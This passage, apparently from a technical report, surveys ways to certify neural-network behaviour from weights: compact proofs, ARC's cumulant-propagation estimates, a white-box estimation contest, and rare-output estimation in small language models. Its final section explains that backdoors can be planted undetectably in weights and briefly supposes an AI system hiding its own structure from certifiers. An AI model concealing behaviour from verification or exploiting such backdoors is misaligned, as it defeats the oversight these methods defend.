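Gross compared the task to explaining how a person grows. One would have to describe the growth processes and also show that no molecule in the body acts like a poison. Interpretability researchers mostly study the structure that produces a behaviour and spend little time ruling out everything that could disrupt it.

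One possible remedy is to retrain the network to shrink the leftover noise, much as certified training makes robustness easier to prove. Another is to stop requiring a proof and assume that the noise behaves like typical noise. ARC, a funder of the original project, takes this second approach.

### Follow-up work

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to a network with ReLU units. It adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and gives the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The network scores each possible answer c with waves of the form cos(k(a + b − c)), which peak at the right answer. Its hidden layer produces these waves by approximating an integral over φ from −π to π:

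∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)]·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c))

Each of the 512 hidden units contributes one rectangle under the curve. The proof can bound the layer's error for all inputs at once by bounding the difference between the rectangles' total area and the true area, which takes one pass over the units.

The resulting bounds on the relative error were between 48% and 70% for the network's four main frequencies, while the real errors were between 3% and 5%. Rectangles that are too high partly cancel those that are too low, but nobody knew how to calculate this effect efficiently, so the proof adds up all the errors as if none cancelled. The bounds also cover only the hidden layer's output, not the network's accuracy. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, from 2026, proves perfect accuracy on modular addition, but only for idealised networks as their width goes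 to infinity, not for trained weights.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues certified accuracy in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). They trained 100 networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Their proof builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because the task is symmetric, running this network once is enough to check it on all 14,400 inputs. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised network's. If the idealised network scores the right answer at least 5 points above every other answer, and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

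The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 for brute force. It certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but nothing for about half. An earlier explanation of these networks gave a bound of zero for all 100. Many of the networks that the new proof couldn't certify turned out not to follow the proposed mechanism, although they had the same design and training task as the others. A new set of weights may therefore need a new explanation as well as a new calculation.

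These failures help interpretability researchers find gaps in an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is. Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and gradually became a way of grading explanations.

The next step was to produce the explanation automatically. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activations in all layers with one short list of features. Instead of going through every input, a proof could bound each feature's effect separately and then bound how much the features interfere with one another. The paper tested this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The bound was informative within a single feed-forward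 layer but vacuous for the whole model. Training the crosscoder to reduce interference raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but also increased reconstruction error by 20%. Gross acknowledged that even without the noise problem, there are so many pairs of features that the method might not save any computation over brute force.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied simpler networks that researchers have trained to replace parts of GPT-2. They used a verifier to bound how far a replacement can differ from the original when words are swapped for synonyms. The certified gap was larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger real differences there, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Retraining one replacement with the verifier's bounds in the objective reduced its certified gap by about 90%. But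 verifiers can't yet carry a set of inputs through the whole model, so they built a separate set for each layer from the activations of particular altered sentences. The results therefore don't combine into a guarantee about GPT-2's answers.

The biggest task for which a whole network has a useful certificate still appears to be finding the largest of 20 numbers, with networks of fewer than 9,000 weights.

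### Whether AI can write the proofs

People had to study these tiny networks closely before they could write proofs about them, and Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on a one-layer transformer. It is hard to see how such close study could work for a model with billions of weights. Gross and colleagues call scaling an open question and argue that the difficulty lies in understanding networks, not in writing proofs. In the interview, Gross didn't expect compact proofs about deployed models unless developers retrain them for the purpose. A proof might treat inputs that differ only in capitalization as the same, but most explanations more complicated than that would make the bound too loose to be useful.

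AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, so people no longer have to. They write in the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks every step and rejects any proof with a mistake. Verifying ordinary software has typically taken 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code, which is much less of a problem if nobody has to write them by hand. Compact proofs also give an AI system a goal that is hard to cheat on, because a short proof with a tight bound has to capture something real about the network, while a plain-English explanation of a neuron can sound convincing and be wrong.

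This reply is about the work of finding a proof, while "compact" refers only to the work of checking one. If a short proof exists and nobody has found it, automation could make an enormous difference, like the reduction from 2^148 operations to 2^29 for the largest of 20 numbers, but an AI system can't write a short proof if every proof is long.

Nobody knows whether trained networks typically allow short proofs. In the best case, a proof needs about one pass over the weights and one over the inputs, instead of a full run of the network on each input. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up. For example, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles to one another. Confirming this for 100,000 particular vectors means comparing about five billion pairs, and Gross thinks a much faster check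 would require solving open problems in computer science. An AI system might solve them, but it would have to make a mathematical discovery, not just write proofs faster.

Worst-case hardness results don't determine whether knowing how a network works can shorten proofs about it. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that small random changes to the weights don't by themselves remove the worst-case difficulty of exact verification, but the theorem is about running time, not proof length.

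Checking can also be slow for less fundamental reasons. Gross's doctoral research included a software proof that would have taken a proof assistant over 4,000 millennia to check. Gross blames almost all such delays on inefficient proof assistants, which engineers can improve.

AI may help more by changing what has to be proved. Gross suggests simplifying the network first, or having an AI system write a new program that follows the same principles and is easier to verify. For many critical tasks, Gross would rather have a general model write ordinary code and then prove that the code is correct. As with randomised smoothing, the certificate would cover the replacement, not the original network.

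## Estimating average behaviour from the weights alone

Proofs about networks often give loose bounds because they have to allow for small errors adding up in the worst possible way. A mechanistic estimate is also deduced from the weights, but it starts from the typical case. Where the exact calculation would take too long, it assumes that quantities are independent or normally distributed, unless some known structure makes that assumption wrong. The estimate is usually much closer to the truth than a worst-case bound, but its accuracy isn't guaranteed.

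### The presumption of independence

ARC's work on such estimates goes back to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Neyman and Xu. Calculating the average of a product X·Y normally requires knowing how X and Y are related. If nobody knows of a relation, the default is to multiply the two averages:

E[X·Y] = E[X]·E[Y]

Here E means the average over random inputs. Anyone who later finds a relation between X and Y should revise the estimate.

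In the small network with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2, suppose x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1). Each hidden unit then averages about 0.564, so the default estimate for the average of h1·h2 is 0.564², or about 0.318, which is exactly right for these weights. If both hidden units had the same weights, h1·h2 would equal h1², which averages 1, and the default estimate would be too low by a factor of about three. Comparing the two units' weights is enough to find this relation and correct the estimate.

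Later discoveries can't invalidate a correct proof, but each new piece of structure can raise or lower an estimate. A developer could exploit this by pointing out only the structure that makes a network look safe. The 2022 paper left open whether a general method could accept sound arguments of this kind and reject misleading ones.

### The average output of the small network

The average of y takes three lines to work out. The sum x1 + x2 follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and so does x1 − x2. If z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, ReLU(z) averages σ/√(2π). Therefore

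E[h1] = √2/√(2π) = 1/√π ≈ 0.564
E[h2] = 1/√π ≈ 0.564
E[y] = 2/√π ≈ 1.128

This result is exact and doesn't require running the network. Sampling would be less accurate. The standard deviation of y is about 1.17, so the average of 10,000 random runs has a standard error of 1.17/100, or about 0.012. Each further decimal place of accuracy would take 100 times as many runs.

The calculation is exact only because the inputs to the hidden units are exactly normal, which stops being true when there is a second hidden layer. For example, the next layer might contain a unit g = ReLU(h1 − h2). The difference h1 − h2 is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both units are inactive, so it can't be normal. The simplest approximation is to treat it as normal anyway, with the correct mean of 0 and the correct variance of about 1.36, which gives g an average of 0.466. The true average, found by adding up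 the network's four cases, is 0.399, so the estimate is 17% too high. A large network has far too many cases to calculate the true average this way.

A better estimate has to account for how far h1 − h2 departs from a normal distribution, which cumulants measure. The first-order cumulants of a set of variables are their means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, and fourth-order ones measure, roughly, how heavy the tails are. For a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero. The third cumulant of h1 − h2 is also zero, because its distribution is symmetric, but the fourth is about 2.24. Including it lowers the estimate for g from 0.466 to 0.442, which removes about a third of the error.

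A network with only two hidden units is a hard case for this approach. In a wide network, the input to each second-layer unit is a sum of hundreds of small terms. Such sums are usually close to normally distributed, so the first guess is much better and the corrections are smaller.

### Cumulant propagation

Using formulas to carry a distribution through a network is an old idea. Frey and Hinton published the formulas for the mean and variance after a ReLU in 1999, and later researchers added the covariances between units. Cumulant propagation, the version that also carries higher cumulants, first appeared in an appendix to the 2022 paper, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. Wu and colleagues refined the method in their May 2026 paper on wide random networks and worked out how its error depends on the network's width.

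The user chooses a maximum order K. The algorithm then works through the network once:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input distribution. For independent standard normal inputs, every variance is 1 and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each multiplication by a weight matrix, transform the cumulants exactly.
3. At each activation function, calculate approximate cumulants for the outputs from those of the inputs.
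4. At the last layer, read off the means.

If the inputs to a layer have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying them by the weight matrix W gives means W·μ and covariance matrix W·Σ·Wᵀ. A third-order cumulant has three indices, one for each unit involved, and the algorithm applies W once to each index. In the small network, the rows of W are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and Σ starts as the identity matrix. W·Σ·Wᵀ has 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so each hidden unit's input has variance 2 and the two inputs are uncorrelated.

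**The activation step.** All the approximation happens here. The algorithm replaces the activation function with a Hermite expansion, a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another when the input is normal. For ReLU and a standard normal input z, it begins

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5·z + 0.199·(z² − 1) + …

The first number is the average output. Because the polynomials are uncorrelated, the covariance between two units also comes out as a simple sum. If their inputs are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have correlation ρ, it is

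Cov[ReLU(z1), ReLU(z2)] ≈ 0.25·ρ + 0.080·ρ² + 0.007·ρ⁴ + …

In a random network 256 units wide, ρ is typically around 1/√256, or 0.06. The first term alone is then accurate to about 2%, and the accuracy improves with width. If the inputs aren't jointly normal, further terms involve their higher cumulants.

**Power cumulants.** The shortcut fails when a unit appears more than once in a cumulant. For example, a unit's variance is its covariance with itself, so ρ is 1 and the first term gives 0.25 instead of the correct 0.341. Widening the network doesn't help. Wu and colleagues therefore also expand powers of the activation function. The average of ReLU(z)² is exactly 0.5, and subtracting the square of the mean, 0.159, gives the correct 0.341. They handle higher-order cumulants with repeated units the same way. If K is odd, the algorithm also keeps one extra number from the next order up, which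 for K = 1 is the sum of all the variances. When they removed both refinements, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

Storage grows quickly with the order of the cumulants. A layer of 256 units has 256³, or 16.8 million, third-order cumulants (many of them equal by symmetry) and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. When K is 3 or more, the table of highest-order cumulants has a regular structure, so the algorithm can store it as products of smaller tables, using about n^(K−1) numbers instead of n^K. This factorised version returns the same answer as the basic one with roughly n times less arithmetic.

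### What the two theorems establish

Wu and colleagues measure error in units that are easy to compare with sampling. An average over N random runs has a mean squared error of 1/N times the variance of a single run. For networks of fixed depth, the error of order-K cumulant propagation shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grows, so the method is about as accurate as averaging n^K random runs.

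Each run takes about n² operations per layer, so n^K samples take about n^(K+2). The basic algorithm takes about n^(K+1), which is fewer by a factor of n. It loses this advantage if the user needs an error slightly below 1/n^K, because it then has to move up to order K + 1, which takes about n^(K+2) operations, the same as sampling. The factorised version reduces the number of operations by another factor of n, so it takes fewer than sampling even in that case.

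The theorems state this for a target mean squared error of ε², leaving out constant factors:

| Method | Running time | Condition on the target error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | n²/ε² | none |
| Basic cumulant propagation (first theorem) | n²/ε² | ε shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n |
| Factorised version (second theorem) | n/ε² | also, ε² is at most of order 1/n² |

Both theorems assume that the inputs are standard normal, that the number of layers is fixed, and that every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n. They also require polynomial activation functions. The networks in the paper's own experiments use ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, so the theorems don't cover them, although Wu and colleagues believe that the proofs can be extended.

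The error guarantee is an average over random weights, so it does not cover a network that has been trained or tampered with. Sampling, by contrast, has the same rate of error for any network with finite variance. ARC regards random networks as the starting point for a method that would follow a network through its training.

### Measured results at width 256

Most of the experiments used random ReLU networks 256 units wide. Wu and colleagues first ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find its true average outputs. They then compared the mean squared error of the factorised algorithms with that of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations:

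| Hidden layers | Error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | larger once K reaches 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the test inputs more evenly than random draws do, reduced the error by a factor of between 1 and 10.

Mechanistic estimates are weakest for deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers of width n, the error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, so the bound depends on the ratio of depth to width. At width 256, this ratio is 1/64 for four layers and 1/32 for eight. Nobody yet knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when depth grows along with width.

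The comparison also leaves out a practical advantage of sampling, which is that a tester can use the spread of the samples to calculate the likely error for the network at hand. Cumulant propagation gives no error bar, and using a higher order is not a reliable check because it can make the estimate worse at small widths. For an ordinary average, a certifier could roughly check the estimate with a few thousand samples, but those would be black-box evidence and might be precise enough to make the estimate unnecessary.

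The method does better with rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. For networks with four hidden layers, propagating third-order cumulants took about as many operations as 5,695 ordinary runs. If that many runs produced no events, the 3/n rule would only show that the probability is below about 0.05%. Cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error under 30%. Sampling would need about six million runs to do as well. The method beat the alternatives down to probabilities of around two in 100 million.

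These are the probabilities a certifier most wants to know, but a modest sample can't confirm estimates of them. The tail of RoMA's fitted normal curve has a similar problem. Cumulant propagation has a better basis for the shape of the tail because it uses the weights to calculate how the distribution departs from normal. But it keeps only the first few terms of that calculation, and it was tested on random networks, where the omitted terms tend to be small. A trained network could have a rare failure that depends on the omitted terms.

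The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so a developer can also use it to train a network. In a small test, Wu and colleagues trained a student network 8 units wide to imitate a random teacher 16 units wide, both with four hidden layers, by reducing the estimated difference between them without running either on any input. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with the same amount of arithmetic. They suspect that the estimates became less accurate as the student's weights stopped being random. Training this way might eventually teach a network to avoid a dangerous event that never appears in its training examples.

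All of these comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the method is often slower than sampling on a real computer, because nobody has yet optimised the code for the hardware. A small fraction of the operations takes most of the running time, so Wu and colleagues expect that better programming can fix this.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The White-Box Estimation Challenge, which ARC ran with the contest platform AIcrowd, let outsiders test these claims. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and a budget of arithmetic operations, and has to return the average activation of every unit for standard normal inputs. The score is the mean squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the budget used, with a lower limit on that share so that an inaccurate program can't win just because it uses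 very little computation. In both main phases, the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

Contestants could use sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid it. This fits ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) call this conjecture the matching sampling principle in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*.

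In Phase 1, by contrast, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, so their ratio of depth to width was 1/8, eight times that of the four-layer networks on which cumulant propagation had done well. If the conjectured formula is right, the error limit for third-order cumulants rises by a factor of 8³, or 512.

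*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026) gives a more detailed explanation. It is a participant's account, compiled with the help of a language model, and covers only teams that published their methods. According to the census, an error in the estimated means passes through each layer of these networks at about its original size, so the errors from 32 layers accumulate. ARC's own third-order program improved accuracy 46-fold at a depth of four layers but only 1.3-fold at 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order program ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

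In one team's analysis, about 97.5% of the error came from a minority of units, roughly 66, whose inputs were often close to zero. A unit that is almost always active or almost always inactive is easy to handle because it is nearly linear. The difficult units switch on and off, and in deep layers they tend to switch together, which treating each unit separately fails to capture.

Correcting the errors one layer at a time made the estimates worse, because errors from different layers partly cancelled one another. In one experiment, a team replaced the estimated means and covariances in every layer with their true values. Even then, the method would have come only about fifth on the public leaderboard, according to an update to the census by its compiler, jamesrahenry (2026).

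The successful samplers were more sophisticated than plain random testing. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026) describes one that pairs every input x with −x, then adjusts the whole set so that its covariances are exactly right. The adjustment alone halved the error and took almost no extra computation. Several teams replaced random inputs with the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions. Others used the weights to quickly identify units that were almost always active or inactive, then simplified or skipped them to save computation. Such methods use white-box access to make testing more efficient, but they still get their answers by running the network.

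Some entries combined the two approaches more closely. Suppose that 10,000 runs of the small network give an average of 0.572 for h1, when the exact value is 0.564. The sampled inputs happened to give high values of h1, so it makes sense to lower the estimate of y by 0.008. Team Puffi made a similar correction at the ninth layer of the contest networks, using averages estimated by a cumulant method. This reduced the final error by 17.6% and improved the result on 34 of 50 networks. A certifier might like this combination because a correction based on an exact average leaves the sampling error bar valid. However, exact averages aren't available at the ninth layer of the contest networks, so errors in the estimated ones can bias the result.

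Team Puffi also built an estimator that avoids sampling. It reconstructs the fourth-order cumulants from a few patterns instead of storing them. In the update, jamesrahenry reports that its error was 77% lower than that of the factorised third-order method, but still about eight times the error from running the same networks on the best evenly spread inputs.

For Phase 2, the organisers chose networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, explicitly to make cumulant methods more competitive. Their depth-to-width ratio is 1/64, the same as that of the four-layer networks in ARC's paper. Phase 2 is therefore a fair test of whether ARC's results hold in larger networks of similar proportions, but not of whether cumulant methods are better in general.

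Methods that work from the weights did well at least partway through the contest. *Everything we tried* (2026), by a contestant known as 504aldo, describes an entry based on factorised third-order cumulants that ranked tenth on the public leaderboard on 10 September. Its score was about 200 times better than the contestant could get with the kinds of sampling that had won Phase 1. The entry used about a quarter of the budget, whereas ARC's published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget at this size. The contestant directed the work and ran the experiments, but the AI model Claude wrote all the code.

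Much of the saving came from storing the third-order cumulants more efficiently. Each layer adds its own departure from normality, which later layers transform. The entry keeps these contributions separate and compresses the older ones, which become simpler as they pass through more layers. Leaving out even one contribution made the error about four times larger.

The largest late gain in accuracy came from the fourth order. The full calculation took too much compute, but 504aldo noticed that an important part of it was nearly proportional to the covariance matrix. Replacing that part with a multiple of that matrix, using one multiplier per layer, halved the error without adding compute.

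The multipliers were fitted to eight of the public networks, so the entry isn't purely deductive. It assumes that a pattern found in some random networks also holds in others, which is reasonable here because the contest draws all its networks in the same way. A certifier could not assume this about a trained network. The entry is only mildly sensitive to the multipliers, though, as raising or lowering all of them by 10% increased the error by at most 2.3%. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered a separate prize for algorithmic ideas, and said in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it was less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

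The leaders in September were slightly more accurate than 504aldo's entry and used about 60% as much computation. They had not published their methods, so it is unclear whether they avoided sampling altogether.

Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. An organiser explains in the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (2026) that the final ranking for prizes depends on a private run with freshly generated networks, not on the public leaderboard. The private run penalises programs tuned to the public networks, which matters because the organisers had already removed two entries from the top of the Phase 1 leaderboard whose accuracy no published method could explain. A participant's forum post says the Phase 2 winners would be announced on 15 November, but a search in early December found no announced results for either phase.

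## Whether the estimates can extend to trained networks

Cumulant propagation does well on wide networks with random weights, but the networks that need certifying are trained ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that a few particular higher-order cumulants can matter much more in a trained network than in a random one, and the method would leave them out. ARC therefore wants to give the estimator extra information about each network's structure. The matching sampling principle is its conjecture that suitable information always exists.

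### The matching sampling principle

ARC set out the principle in November 2025. The benchmark is the average of N random runs, which has an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the network's output. ARC's alternative is an estimator, an algorithm that reads the network's weights together with an explanation of their structure. In its first version, the principle states that every network design has an estimator, and every set of weights has an explanation, that meet these conditions for every N:

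- The explanation is no longer than the list of weights, apart from a constant factor.
- The estimator takes no longer than N runs of the network, again apart from a constant factor.
- The estimator's squared error is at most V/N.
- The estimator is mechanistic.

This version fails because the explanation could contain the answer. If a network's average output is 0.37, the explanation can be the number 0.37, and the estimator can copy it.

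ARC's final version prevents this by splitting the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to give the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and its squared error, averaged over c, only has to match that of sampling. The same explanation must work for every c. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10^30 averages, far too many to list.

In the small example network, where y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the context could be x1 and the remainder x2. If x1 is fixed at c and x2 is standard normal, the average of y is

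2·(c·Φ(c) + φ(c))

where Φ is the normal distribution function and φ is the bell curve itself. This gives 0.80 for c = 0 and 2.17 for c = 1. One short formula covers every context, which is the kind of explanation ARC has in mind.

A certifier can use an explanation only if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version of its conjecture, called "train and explain". A training algorithm turns random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, into finished weights. ARC conjectures that every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm, which uses the same random choices to build the explanation and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining takes as long as training, the total time doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

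The principle doesn't require the estimator to check that the explanation is true, which limits its use for certification. A false explanation could make the estimate wrong without any warning, whereas a bad explanation in a compact proof only weakens the bound. ARC considered requiring checkable explanations, but expects that this would multiply the running time by the size of the network, which it doesn't think is feasible in practice.

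*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that the error condition is also very weak for rare failures. If a failure has a small probability p, the variance is about p, so sampling with N runs has a squared error of about p/N. Always answering zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever N is below 1/p. For a failure that happens once in a billion inputs, an estimator that always answers zero does at least as well as sampling with up to a billion runs. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

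### How structure can replace samples

ARC illustrates the possible gain with a detector that labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each condition holds for one input in a million, and the network's structure shows that the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is 10^-18. Estimating this probability by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

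The saving depends entirely on the evidence for independence. If all three conditions actually hold together on one input in a billion, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the error. Butler and Finelli had the same worry about redundant flight software. In ARC's proposal, the evidence for independence would instead come from analysing the computation.

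### The argument for the principle

The main argument is that a deviation too large to be chance must have a structural reason. ARC's example is a circuit that takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A simple calculation gives an estimated average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. If the circuit's outputs were like independent coin flips, their average over all 2^100 inputs would be almost exactly 0.5, so something must explain the gap.

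Different parts of the circuit may reuse the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. Given an explanation that describes the correlation, the estimator can correct for it without running the circuit.

Another possibility is that only the first ten bits affect the output. There are then 1,024 cases, and an average of 0.49 over 1,024 coin flips is unremarkable. The explanation needs to include only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can use its time to check the 1,024 cases. If it has time for only 512, it can check those and assume an average of 0.5 for the rest. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give. This modest improvement shows why ARC claims only that estimators can match sampling in general.

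Mathematicians and physicists often reason this way. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) notes that the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle". Christiano argues that people have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a computational experiment. If so, neural networks would be harder to explain than earlier cases only because they are bigger.

The argument makes it plausible that a reason exists but doesn't show that the reason is short. David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, gives the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample. It states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but Matolcsi and others at ARC looked for a simple argument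 for it and couldn't find one.

The principle is also not precisely stated. Sampling already meets its time condition and, on average, its error condition, so the principle is interesting only because it requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a word the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has never formally defined. ARC researcher Mike Winer stresses in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that the rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles tested behaviour applies to a network's parts as well as its outputs. If two neurons were correlated on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that they are correlated on others. It may choose at random which parts to examine closely, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative.

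This rule is clear enough to guide research, but a conjecture that depends on it can't strictly be proved or refuted, although specific cases can. In 2025, ARC found mechanistic algorithms that compete with sampling for several random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. None of these problems has the kind of learned structure that an explanation is supposed to describe. For structured problems, Winer writes that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

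### Estimating rare outputs of small language models

Before ARC stated the principle, two of its researchers tried to estimate the probabilities of rare events in trained networks. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three small transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. They generated prompts in eight ways, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words, always choosing each token independently. They tried to estimate the probability that a particular rare token would be the model's top prediction for the next token.

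The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. The tests then used up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The rarest of these appeared only about four times, so even their "true" probabilities are rough. Each estimation method had a budget of about 65,000 runs, in which plain sampling would usually find no example of a given token.

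Two of the methods use importance sampling, which tests inputs from a different distribution and corrects for the change. Suppose an event happens on one input in a million, and the tester makes the inputs that cause it 10,000 times more common. The event then happens on 1% of inputs, and the tester weights each occurrence by 1/10,000. The simpler method uses gradients to find which tokens raise the target's score and makes those tokens more common, treating each position in the prompt separately. The other takes a random walk through possible prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

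The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations and don't need to find a prompt that produces the target. The basic one fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, much as RoMA does for image classifiers. Quadratic logit decomposition is more ambitious:

1. Run the model on about 65,000 random prompts and record the activations just before the output.
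2. Split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies along a direction chosen to matter a great deal for the target token.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations.
4. Calculate the share of these that would make the target the top prediction.

Step 3 assumes the two parts are independent, which is the presumption of independence from ARC's 2022 paper. Sorting the first parts avoids going through all 4.3 billion combinations to calculate the share.

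The table shows the factor by which each method's estimates were typically too high or too low. These factors are converted from the study's average squared errors in log probability.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4 | 6 | 7 |
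| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

All four methods beat the constant guess, which stands in for plain sampling because plain sampling can't tell these tokens apart. The two best are forms of importance sampling, so they are better described as efficient testing than as white-box analysis. Quadratic logit decomposition is closer to analysis, although it also starts from sampled runs. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more runs, it improved for a while but stayed worse than importance sampling, which suggests the independence assumption is the main source of error.

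A more basic limit of importance sampling is that it has to find inputs that cause the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that output as zero, whereas treating the output as random gives a good estimate of 2^-256. Every method that relies on finding a trigger would likewise miss a dangerous behaviour whose trigger is just as hard to find.

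The figures in the table also make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which made the error measures undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in real use. They propose an error measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

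They also propose a new estimator, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if one in ten sets of activations passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those that pass each threshold also passes the next, nine thresholds reach a probability of one in a billion. At each step, the algorithm discards the sets that fail, copies the others, and varies the copies slightly while keeping them typical of the model's activations. When the measure treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new estimator beat the strongest earlier method in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model.

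When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A certifier would normally prefer overestimates, but a tendency to overestimate doesn't guarantee an upper limit, and both methods, like RoMA, rely on approximating the tail of a distribution. The experiments are also very different from the behaviour that worries ARC, since they concern single tokens, which a developer could easily filter out.

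### Weights that conceal what they compute

Cryptography provides a serious objection to any method that starts from finished weights. An obfuscator rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. More precisely, if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. Most cryptographers believe this is possible, and in 2021 researchers constructed an obfuscator whose security rests on well-studied assumptions. A neural network is a program, so someone could in principle obfuscate one.

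Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, worked out what this means for detecting backdoors. Their defender has a complete description of a program, receives one input, and must decide whether that input sets off a backdoor. The answer depends on how complicated the program may be:

- If an algorithm can efficiently learn programs of that kind from examples, an efficient defence also exists. The defender learns fresh copies from ordinary examples and checks whether they agree with the program on the suspicious input. The copies are unlikely to include the backdoor, because it affects so few inputs.
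- For decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, there is a much faster defence if inputs are uniformly random. The defender only has to check whether the tree asks unusually many questions before answering.
- For general programs of reasonable size, no efficient defence works in every case if obfuscation is possible.

A defender with unlimited computing time could succeed if the backdoor affects a small enough share of inputs, so the obstacle is limited computation rather than missing information. Other cryptographic work shows that, under standard assumptions, a malicious developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the finished weights will detect.

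These theorems are about deliberate attackers, and they don't show that ordinary training hides a network's structure. For many uses, a certifier could reasonably assume that nobody obfuscated the network. That assumption is harder to defend if the developer has a financial reason to pass certification, or if the AI system itself might hide something.

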